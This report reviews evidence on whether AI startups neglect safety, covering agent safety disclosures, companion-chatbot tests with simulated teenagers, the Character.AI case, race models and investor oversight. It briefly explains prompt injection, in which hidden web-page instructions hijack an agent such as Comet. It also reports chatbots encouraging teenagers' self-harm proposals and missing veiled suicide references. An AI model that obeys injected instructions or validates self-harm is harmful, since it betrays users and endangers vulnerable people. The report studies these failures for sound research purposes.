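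*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) draws on 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It concludes that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support work on fairness, safety and similar concerns. The people at startups in these studies often understood why the work mattered, but their companies were struggling to survive and had no dedicated team to do it.

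That conclusion rests on six of the 161 studies. More than 120 reported that companies in general gave this work less priority than building products, and specialists at large companies also complained of too little time and too few colleagues. Practice has improved in some respects. Before 2023, employees often tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment, while more recent studies describe regular procedures and specialist jobs. Deng and colleagues caution that few of the studies deal specifically with generative AI, so the findings may not apply to the startups now building on rented models.

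### What companies disclose about newer products

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little supervision. They searched public documents for 45 kinds of information about each agent and gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23.

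The large AI companies disclosed the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with published information in all eight safety categories, while agents from two younger companies, Manus and Moonshot AI, had information in only one. But a company that publishes nothing may still test its product, and a large company has more staff to write reports. Established suppliers of business software also disclosed little, and tended to publish security certificates instead of test results for their agents.

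Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The lack of a published evaluation can matter because Comet carries out tasks without asking the user for approval, and security researchers found in 2025 that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

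Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported weaknesses, including products from large companies such as Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Security researchers probably look hardest at famous products, so a small developer with no reported incidents may simply have attracted less attention. The index covers only prominent agents, and even its startups are much larger or better known than a typical small developer.

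### How companion chatbots respond to teenagers in danger

Product tests don't rely on what companies publish. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash et al., 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character, and ten general assistants. In each conversation, a researcher posed as a teenager and described suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or drug use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

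| Result | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 11% | 73% |
| Company had a policy on self-harm content | 47% | 100% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is between general assistants and companion chatbots, not between large and small companies. A companion chatbot has to stay in character, which may make it harder for developers to get it to recognise an emergency. The general assistants also had a median of 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the companion chatbots, so their developers had more users to learn from and more reason to worry about public attention.

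*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports a smaller simulation in which ten therapy and companion chatbots each responded to six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers. The chatbots supported the proposals in almost a third of cases, and none opposed all six. The two companion chatbots did worst, supporting an average of 3.5 proposals each, while the eight therapy chatbots supported an average of 1.5.

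All ten chatbots responded immediately to explicit mentions of suicide or violence. But when a depressed girl talked of joining her AI friends "in eternity", three of them failed to recognise that she meant suicide and encouraged her. Their developers had apparently spent something on safety precautions. A filter for dangerous words is cheap to build, but getting a chatbot to recognise a veiled threat of suicide requires realistic tests and probably advice from people who work with suicidal teenagers.

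### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed chatbots at Google before founding Character.AI (named as Character Technologies in the Florida lawsuit) in 2021. Google had refused to release one of those chatbots, partly because of safety concerns. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun, and that he wanted to move quickly instead of waiting years to solve every problem. Character.AI's service, which let people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022 and accepted users as young as 13.

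| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz leads a $150 million investment that values the company at $1 billion |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old user in Florida kills himself |
| August 2024 | Google pays to use the company's technology and rehires both founders |
| October 2024 | The boy's mother sues, and the company announces new protections for minors |
| December 2024 | The company announces a separate model for teenagers |
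| March 2025 | It introduces weekly activity reports for parents |
| November 2025 | It stops under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters |
| January 2026 | The company, its founders and Google agree to settle with the boy's mother and other families |
| October 2026 | The company is bankrupt |

According to the mother's complaint, the boy had discussed suicide with a chatbot. The case became public about two years after Character.AI's public launch. That day, the company said it had recently added a message directing users to a suicide prevention line if they typed certain phrases about self-harm. It also said it had spent the previous six months hiring more safety staff.

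A message of this kind costs very little compared with $150 million, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay. This makes the case stronger evidence of underinvestment than a missing policy or a low test score, but it doesn't show why the company waited. The founders may have underestimated the danger or been too busy keeping a fast-growing service running to think about it.

Character.ai's early safeguards may not have been enough. In newly public passages of a lawsuit, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The conversations took place in 2025, after the company introduced its first protections, and some allegedly involved children. After the company added further protections, Oberoi tried to get similar replies in October 2026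 and couldn't.

There is less evidence that investors caused the problem. The company was training its own expensive models, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) describes significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits. Such a company has good reason to keep people using its product for as long as possible. But this doesn't show that an investor demanded that it put growth ahead of safety, and the founders seem to have already wanted to move quickly before they raised the money.

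The order of events shows how investors can escape the cost of an accident. According to press reports, the August 2024 deal with Google was worth about $2.7 billion and bought out Character.AI's investors. This was six months after the boy's death and two months before his mother sued. Those investors had taken their profit by the time the company went bankrupt.

Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI must now compete with its other creditors. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits in the United States. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its laws, but it can't simply collect any money it wins. The families who settled in January had also been able to pursue Google.

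### Comparing startups with larger companies

The Character.AI case, like the scandals at Uber and FTX, can't show whether startups are less careful than other companies. Large companies have released unsafe products too. Oberoi mentions earlier complaints about chatbots that suggested putting glue on pizza or mixing lethal substances. The products involved included Google's search summaries and ChatGPT. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after parents sued over their son's suicide and six months after Character.AI introduced its reports for parents.

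Product managers at companies of various sizes also report doing the easier things first. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of product managers who use generative AI, about 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice. While 42.6% had taken a training course, only 25.4% had audited their tools and 14.2% had done red teaming, which means attacking one's own product to find its faults.

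A company can deliberately neglect safety without having an overconfident founder. One person interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming, said their company put shareholders first because safety violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. The company didn't want to be the least compliant, but would "aim to be the second least". Whoever made that decision understood the risk fairly well and expected other people to bear it.

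A fair comparison of small and large developers would test similar products. Researchers could give the same conversations to companion chatbots from startups and large companies, and have doctors rate the replies without knowing which company's chatbot wrote them. They would also need to record which general model each product used. A startup's chatbot might respond well only because the model's provider had already done the safety work, or badly because the startup had added instructions that weakened the model's safeguards.

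Even if startups did worse, the comparison wouldn't show why. The clinic assistant's founders might skip an outside test because they lack money, are overconfident, face competition or have limited liability.

Researchers could separate some of these reasons by offering free tests to startups chosen at random. The table shows what different results might suggest.

| What the founders do | Likely obstacle |
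|---|---|
| Accept the free test and fix the faults it finds | Lack of money or expertise |
| Refuse unless the test can run after the launch | Time, because of competitors or investors |
| Refuse because they are sure the product would pass, and later tests show it wouldn't | Overconfidence |
| Accept the test but fix only faults that would hurt paying customers | Harm to outsiders costs the company too little |

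A founder might also refuse a test to hide a fault they already suspect, because written proof of it could help a victim in court. Before offering the test, the researchers could ask founders to predict their product's error rate and pay them for accurate predictions. Founders who expected a bad result and refused the test would be avoiding evidence, not acting out of overconfidence.

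## Competition as a rival explanation

A founder might put off a free safety test until after the launch because a competitor is about to launch, even if the founder is not overconfident about the product and has no impatient investor.

Suppose two self-funded companies each build an assistant for medical clinics. Their founders judge the risk correctly, and each company can pay for any harm it causes. The market is worth $2 million in profit before the cost of tests and accidents. Testing costs each company $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of its expected losses, but takes a month. If only one company tests, the other launches first and takes 70% of the market. The table shows what a company earns.

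| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |
| Company skips the tests | $1.1 million | $0.7 million |

A company earns $200,000 more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and earn $700,000 each, although each would have earned $900,000 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on AI companies, which risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release to run more tests.

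The example assumes that tests delay the launch and that the company that launches later never wins its customers back. Several economic models published in 2026 make different assumptions about competition and reach different conclusions about safety.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it. When more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

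Once the market passes a critical size, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a company that stayed out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway.

Invented numbers show how this works. Winning safely is worth 100 points to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company 300. If one company races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 40%. If a second company joins, the chance rises to 45%, and the newcomer has an even chance of winning. Its expected scores are:

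*Stay out: −0.40 × 300 = −120*

*Join: 0.55 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.45 × 300 = −107.5*

The second company joins the race, although both would score zero if neither raced. A founder could therefore call AI dangerous, build it anyway, and have judged the odds correctly. Overconfidence isn't needed to explain this behaviour, though it could make it worse.

Rival firms don't always race, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

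The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down together because each can respond if the other speeds up. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh note, the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them.

The models also differ on whether one company can slow the others by its own example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a convincing promise to move more cautiously can lead competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals only partly follow when one laboratory slows down, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all of them.

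These models fit the leading laboratories better than small developers. If a small developer sold a faulty clinic assistant, its competitors would survive, and they might even gain customers.

### Launching now or testing first

The model in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, is closer to the case of the clinic assistant. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can launch it in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to launch. Launching reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one, but only after paying for the harm. A company that launches a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. It may have improved the product with data from its users, who may also find it inconvenient to switch.

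Suppose a company selling alone would earn $1 million per period from a safe product and lose $9.5 million on an unsafe one. The chance that the product is unsafe is 10%. Launching immediately would lose the company $50,000 on average in the first period:

*0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $9.5 million = −$50,000*

If private tests catch every fault, the two companies would earn most in total by waiting. But each also has something to gain from launching before the other:

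*chance that both products are safe × (first company's share − 50%) × $1 million*

The table assumes an 85.5% chance that both products are safe.

| Share the first company keeps | Gain from launching first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | $17,100 | Both wait and test |
| 55% | $42,750 | Both wait, or both launch untested |
| 60% | $85,500 | Both launch untested |

At 60%, the gain exceeds the $50,000 loss, so each company launches whatever it expects the other to do. At 55%, a company would rather wait if its rival waits. But if the rival launches, launching too becomes worthwhile, because the two would split the market and each company's expected loss would fall to $25,000. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

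Application developers that rent the same model may be especially prone to this race. If one developer's product is safe, its rival's is likely to be safe too, so both are more likely to survive and compete for the same customers. But sharing a model can also delay launches. If private tests are unreliable, each company may wait for the other to launch and reveal whether the model is safe. Competition can then make companies launch later than would be best for their combined profit.

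Making companies pay the right amount for harm doesn't prevent the race. Choi and colleagues calculate that a company should pay less than the full harm, because it receives only part of its product's benefits. If customers gain $2 million for every $1 million of profit, and an unsafe product does $28.5 million of harm, the company should pay a third of the harm, or $9.5 million. The companies in the example would already owe that amount, and at a 60% share they still launch without testing.

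### Why competition can increase safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition among application developers. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much further safety training to pay for, and finally how much to sell.

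Accidents, such as wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost a firm money through fines or a damaged reputation. The firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a + b / s^β*

Here *s* is the product's level of safety training, *b* is the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* determines how quickly those costs fall. The remaining costs, *a*, stay the same however much training the firm buys.

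Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm gains from those customers, but its rivals' losses cancel out that gain for the industry as a whole.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to products that are moderately close substitutes, assuming that doubling safety training halves accident costs. It covers cases in which the firms do some of the training themselves. A level of 100 is what each firm chooses when there are only two firms.

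| Competing firms | Level each firm chooses | Best level for industry profit | Best level for profit and customers' benefit combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten firms, each chooses twice the safety level that would maximise industry profit. That is still a third less than it would choose with only one rival, because it sells less and so gains less from each improvement. More competition can therefore make products less safe even while safety stays above the level that would maximise industry profit.

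The last column also counts customers' benefit from the product, because the safety level the industry prefers isn't necessarily good for anyone else. With two or five firms, safety falls short of the best level by this measure. The column leaves out the harm accidents do to customers that the firms don't pay for.

The provider may invest too little in safety training even from the industry's point of view. The training helps every firm, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through fees. As a group, the firms would pay for more training, but each negotiates separately. Making the provider liable for part of the firms' existing accident costs wouldn't help, because it would recover the money through higher fees.

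These results weaken the idea that small developers neglect safety because they face so many competitors. In Tsoy's model, competition gives developers a reason to spend more on safety than the industry would like, and the provider, often a much larger company, may be the one that spends too little. A developer that spends nothing could even be acting sensibly, because a provider with enough firms to serve may do so much safety training that none of them gains by adding more.

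But the firms invest only because accidents cost them money, which happens only if customers notice the accidents and leave or a regulator imposes fines. Clinics might abandon an assistant that injures patients, if they hear about the injuries. Customers have much less reason to leave a company whose voice generator helped a fraudster deceive a stranger. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes, firms that go bankrupt before paying for an accident, and the possibility that the AI model helps a firm drive its competitors out of business.

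Safety training in Tsoy's model also never delays a launch, whereas in the model by Choi and colleagues delay is the main drawback of being careful. Each model could be accurate for different precautions. Competition may encourage a startup to fix faults that its customers complain about, since it can fix them while selling the product. But competition may also discourage the startup from spending a month on tests before launch, particularly tests for harm that only outsiders would suffer.

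### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment with human players gives some idea of how people behave when they have a rival but no company or investors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

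The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but this result was less consistent.

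Competition may therefore lead people with no special taste for risk to make risky choices. But Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player an opponent, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more careful alone. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike an accident that injures a patient.

To separate the possible causes using evidence from real startups, researchers would need to compare cases where one cause differs and the others are roughly the same. They could measure how many weeks each company tests a product before release, then make the comparisons below.

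| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed and self-funded startups in one market | Competitors and customers | More ambitious founders may seek venture money |
| Founders and hired managers running similar companies | Competitors and type of funding | Boards may replace founders because the company is already in trouble |
| One startup before and after a funding round | Founders and most competitors | The money can also pay for safety staff |
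| One startup before and after a rival's surprise launch | Founders and investors | The rival's mistakes may reveal new dangers |

The funding comparison would be more convincing if it included startups that received a similar amount as a grant, which would give them the extra money without new investors. If both groups hired safety staff but only the venture-backed startups shortened their tests, investor pressure would be a more likely explanation than competition.

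No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons for safety at AI startups. In a survey, Bessen and colleagues compared startups with and without institutional funding, but they asked about ethical principles rather than tests before release. A study described by Rutgers concluded that digital startups dependent on venture capital put growth ahead of their users and wider social concerns. The study examined venture-financed startups, so it can't easily separate their investors' influence from the pressure of a crowded market.

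Two other studies address closely related questions. *Risky Business* (Norbäck, Persson and Tåg, 2024) sets out conditions under which venture-backed startups choose riskier research and growth strategies than independent ones, but its theory is about commercial risk. *Beneficial, Harmful, or Both?* (Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte, 2023) found that, among large American companies that invest in startups, product recalls were most common at those with a moderate amount of such investment. The recalled products belonged to the investing companies, so the result provides little evidence about safety at the startups.

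Even good data might not give each cause a fixed share of the blame. Suppose researchers found these average testing times:

| | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Self-funded startup | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Venture-backed startup | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

Competition shortens testing by two weeks even at self-funded startups. A venture-backed startup with a close rival tests for four weeks less than a self-funded one without a rival, but how much of that difference is due to each cause depends on which is added first. Adding the rival first attributes two weeks to competition and two to venture funding, while adding the funding first attributes three weeks to competition and one to funding.

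Gan faced the same problem when separating two reasons why three leading laboratories might develop AI too fast. They compete for customers, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing competition before the other cause eliminated more than 90% of the extra risk from racing. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounted for 65% of that risk. When Gan assumed a 25% chance instead, the average fell to 44%.

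## Investor checks, funding conditions and board control

If a rival is about to launch, the clinic assistant's founders may want to cut their safety tests short, but their investors might be able to stop them. The table lists the investors' main powers, roughly in the order they can use them.

| Power | Possible use at the clinic assistant company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before investing | Have doctors test the product with their own questions | Another investor may skip the checks and win the deal |
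| Promises in the contract | Founders state that they know of no injuries and promise to report any | Suing the company takes money from a business the investors partly own |
| Conditions on later money | Pay part of the round only after an outside test | Investors can waive the condition |
| Information rights | Receive error rates and complaints along with the accounts | Somebody has to understand them |
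| Board votes | Refuse to approve a launch without tests | Founders may control the board |
| Replacing the founder | Appoint a chief executive who will wait for the results | The company may lose the person who knows the product best |

Investors have long used these powers for commercial purposes. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 venture investments made between 1987 and 1999. In about 15% of them, investors held back part of the promised money until the company met a condition. About 17% of the contracts set financial targets, and 9% set other targets, such as a patent or a new version of the product. One contract gave investors a majority on the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. In 41% of the contracts, founders who left early would lose some of their shares, which makes the threat of dismissal more serious.

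These contracts generally gave investors more control if the company did badly and founders more if it did well. That lets investors step in when the business is struggling, but a dangerous product may sell very well, and investors could then have the least power over a founder when the product is reaching the most people.

Investors held most of the board seats in 25% of Kaplan and Stromberg's cases, founders did in 14%, and neither had a majority in the rest. Ewens and Malenko (2025) found in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* that founders typically control the board at first. An independent director usually holds the deciding vote after the second funding round, and investors take control later. A startup may therefore launch its first product before anyone can outvote the founder.

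Founders tend to control the board when investors have plenty of money and compete to fund them. ECGI's *Board dynamics over startup life cycle* gives the extreme example of FTX, which raised billions of dollars while its founder was the only director. Founders of popular AI startups probably have strong bargaining power too.

Investors have also given up one way to pressure founders. In 79% of the contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors could demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. That right appeared in only 0.6% of deals in Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers 162 financings the law firm handled, 41% of them related to AI. The two samples differ, but the gap is large.

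Investors in AI startups have less time for checks as well. According to PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026), the median time between an AI startup's funding rounds fell from 1.6 years in 2024 to 1.3 years by the first quarter of 2026. More frequent rounds give investors more chances to set conditions, but a founder with several offers can choose the investor who asks for the least.

### What investors ask AI startups

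Venture contracts are usually private, so it is hard to know how many AI startups have promised investors that they will run safety tests. Some investors publish the questions they ask before investing. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) starts with three questions for a 15-minute call. Can the founders give an unscripted demonstration using the investor's own inputs? What is the profit margin on AI revenue? Who are the three biggest customers, and what do they use the product for every day?

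The demonstration could reveal a dangerous answer, but the first main concern on the checklist is whether the AI is real. Its example is the allegation that Builder.ai secretly relied on human engineers for work the company said was automated. An investor could confirm that the clinic assistant runs on a real model, has loyal customers and makes money, and still not know how often it recommends a harmful dose.

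Radical Ventures, a fund that invests only in AI, has published a framework for assessing whether startups use AI safely and responsibly. It is based on the material the fund uses in its own checks. This shows that some AI investors consider safety, but not how many.

The most direct evidence is a survey of 56 venture investors that Reframe Venture, a network promoting responsible investment, ran with two partners between September 2025 and February 2026. Fehlinger (2026) announced the results in March in *Pioneering VC Survey*. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe's research lead, and UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) give further figures.

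| Investors' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | 73% |
| The same answer, among investors with more than five years' experience | 83% |
| Their firm has enough expertise in responsible AI | 27% |
| Their firm's assessment of AI risks is "good" | 14% |
| Their firm includes responsible AI in its checks before investing | Fewer than half |

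The 73% is about 41 people and the 14% is about eight. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 14% could easily come from a true figure anywhere from 5% to 23%.

The sample wasn't random, either. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) invited readers of the network's own newsletter to take part. Fifty investors had replied by then, and the organisers hoped for 100 but ended up with 56. Readers of a newsletter about responsible investment are more likely than other investors to think it pays.

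The organisers also have an interest in the results. Reframe offers membership and training in responsible AI, so a finding that investors care about the subject but lack expertise helps Reframe attract customers. One of its partners, Project Liberty Institute, campaigns for an AI economy that gives people more control over their data.

The bias makes the 73% less convincing and the low figures more worrying. If fewer than half of a sympathetic group check for responsible AI, the share among all venture investors is probably lower. "Responsible AI" also covers topics such as data handling and dependence on a single supplier, so even investors who check for it may not ask whether the product could hurt anyone.

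Lack of expertise could explain why so many investors believe in responsible AI but so few check for it. Investors also complained about unclear regulation, which bothered them more than the cost of complying. But an investor risks nothing by saying that responsible companies do better, while refusing a popular startup could mean missing the fund's one big success.

Reframe and its partners released a tool in December 2025 to help investors with these checks. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes a set of questions that vary with a startup's industry and stage. They cover the company's strengths and blind spots, hidden technical problems, and how its choice of data and suppliers affects reliability, users' trust and legal compliance. Reframe says investors should use the questions to decide where to look more closely,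 rather than simply send them to founders as a form.

The tool could help an investor who knows little about AI notice that the clinic assistant's founders have no plan for a change in the model they rent. It would be less useful if the founders gave a confident but wrong answer and nobody tested the product. The software company Zendesk supported the tool's development, and the organisers call it a first version. They haven't published evidence that startups whose investors use it have fewer accidents.

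### Pressure from limited partners

Venture funds might check startups more carefully if their own investors insisted on it. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports on interviews and a survey of 26 large limited partners. Three-quarters considered the harm that data and AI technology does to others a significant long-term investment risk.

Unlike venture funds, large limited partners have a reason to care about this harm. They own small parts of hundreds or thousands of companies, so damage that one company does to another may lower their own returns. In the earlier example of a possible $2 billion disaster, the safety step would have cost the developer $6.6 million more than it saved, but would have reduced the victims' expected losses by $15.6 million.

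Suppose a venture fund owns 14% of the developer, and a pension fund supplied 10% of the venture fund's money. Ignoring fees, the safety step costs the venture fund about $924,000 and the pension fund about $92,000. If the victims are all companies and the pension fund owns 1% of each, the step saves the pension fund $156,000. The pension fund therefore gains about $64,000 overall from a safety step that the venture fund would oppose.

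This works only if the limited partner owns a large enough share of the companies harmed. In the example, a pension fund that owned less than about 0.6% of them would side with the venture fund. Harm to patients or fraud victims hardly affects a pension fund's investments, although it may affect the fund's own members.

Even limited partners who want safer startups have trouble judging how safe a startup is. Only 19% of limited partners in the survey thought they had enough expertise to develop an approach to responsible AI investment, compared with 75% for environmental, social and governance matters in general. Most relied on venture managers' knowledge and admitted they couldn't evaluate those managers properly.

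Pandian and Dunbar, who work for the investor network PRI, mention that limited partners may also fear being left out of a fund if they press managers on such issues. They recommend a standard questionnaire for venture funds. If most limited partners send the same questions, a manager can't easily avoid the questions by choosing less demanding investors.

Some large limited partners already require reports on AI, according to Reframe Venture. About half of the venture investors it surveyed expected the subject to come up when they next raised a fund. In the United States, limited partners have begun asking directly about AI risks. European funds also reported strong pressure, but said it had not increased much in recent years. A weak fundraising market makes these questions harder for funds to ignore, though the most successful funds can still turn limited partners away.

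### Private equity and people's safety

Private equity firms have much more control over companies than venture funds do. They buy whole businesses, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and sell them several years later. Studies of people's safety after these buyouts show what investors do when founders can't outvote them.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of publicly traded American companies between 1997 and 2007. It compared the change in injuries at each workplace, measured over the four years before and after the buyout, with the change at up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry that private equity firms had not bought.

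Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the other workplaces. For an average workplace, with 448 employees, this meant about three or four fewer injuries a year. The improvement began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Government safety inspectors were also 22% to 29% less likely to find serious violations, which suggests that companies weren't just reporting fewer injuries.

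The new owners may have profited from lower injury rates, because companies whose rates fell more were more likely to go public later. Fewer injuries can mean fewer lost working days, fines and lawsuits, and cheaper insurance.

Board changes don't seem to explain the fall in injuries. Injuries did not fall more at companies that appointed a new chair or put the private equity firm's executives on the board, and they fell less at companies that changed chief executive. Cohn and colleagues interviewed executives, who described closer monitoring throughout the company and more detailed data on how each site was running. Monthly figures on errors and complaints might therefore improve safety at an AI startup more than adding another investor to the board.

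The researchers found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small. Managers of listed companies may neglect safety to meet short-term profit targets, and a buyout can relieve that pressure. If this explains the improvement, investors may do less to make startups safer, since startups aren't listed. Startups also face short-term pressure to secure their next funding round.

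*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite effect in American nursing homes. Private equity firms bought 1,674 homes in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017. The study covered 4.2 million people who had short stays in for-profit homes under Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people.

A simple comparison of death rates would be misleading because the homes took healthier patients after the buyouts. The researchers instead used patients' tendency to choose a home nearby. Living closer to a private equity home makes a person more likely to go there but, as far as the researchers could tell, is unrelated to how ill they are, so differences in distance work somewhat like random assignment to homes.

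By this method, going to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm increased the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%, compared with about 2% in the simple comparison. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% less time per patient. But the homes increased the number of registered nurses, and the sickest patients seemed to receive care of the same quality as before. The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

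Gupta and colleagues couldn't fully account for how private equity firms choose which nursing homes to buy, so their result may not apply to other homes. But they found no sign that care was already getting worse before the buyouts.

The most likely reason for the opposite results is who pays for the harm. An injured warehouse worker costs the employer money, and inspectors can visit without warning. A nursing home may lose very little money when a patient dies early. The government provides about 75% of an average home's revenue, and patients and their families respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings. Quality declined mainly at homes that relied more heavily on Medicare. One of the researchers told Quartz that the homes have little incentive to provide better care (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*).

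Two other studies support this explanation. Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts, and diners can easily go elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which private equity ownership improved nurse staffing where nursing homes faced more competition and worsened it where they faced little.

Giving investors more control over the company that makes the clinic assistant would probably reduce faults that make clinics cancel their contracts, but it might do little for patients whose injuries nobody traces back to the product. A company whose voice generator helps fraudsters has even less incentive to prevent harm than the nursing homes do, because its victims aren't customers. More investor control could make that company both more profitable and more harmful.

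### Why biotechnology investors pay for safety evidence

A biotechnology company can't profit from a new drug until it has shown a regulator that the drug is safe and works. Investors therefore have a financial reason to pay for safety tests, and they often release money in stages as the results come in. Cooley found that investors paid in instalments in 31.7% of the life sciences deals it handled in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no comparable figure for technology companies.

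Ng's *Milestones and money* describes deals in which investors agree to the whole round on one set of terms but pay the later instalments only when the company reaches certain milestones. A good milestone is easy to verify. People can argue about whether a company has met "Show good preclinical progress", but it is clear to everyone whether it has applied to test a drug in people and passed the regulator's review without a halt. The contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied included similar conditions, such as requiring a company to complete new clinical tests before receiving more money.

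The clinic assistant's investors could copy this by paying $12 million of a $19.4 million round immediately and the rest after an outside test. They would have to decide how many dangerous answers were acceptable, who would choose the questions, and what would happen if the founders switched to a new model the week after the test. Drug companies face some of the same difficulties, but their regulator makes many of these decisions for them.

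Staged funding also matters because small companies may be reluctant to abandon a bad product. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs from publicly traded companies. Phase one trials mainly test safety, phase two also tests whether the drug works, and phase three repeats both tests with many more patients. Young companies here are those that hadn't yet successfully developed a drug.

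| | Established companies | All young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from the first phase to the second | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Second-phase patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs that moved from the second phase to the third | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Young companies took more drugs into the second phase of trials, but those drugs worked less well. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that this is because managers with only one or two drugs may lose their company if they stop developing one, while managers at a large company can move on to another drug. They note that overoptimism about the drug would have the same effect.

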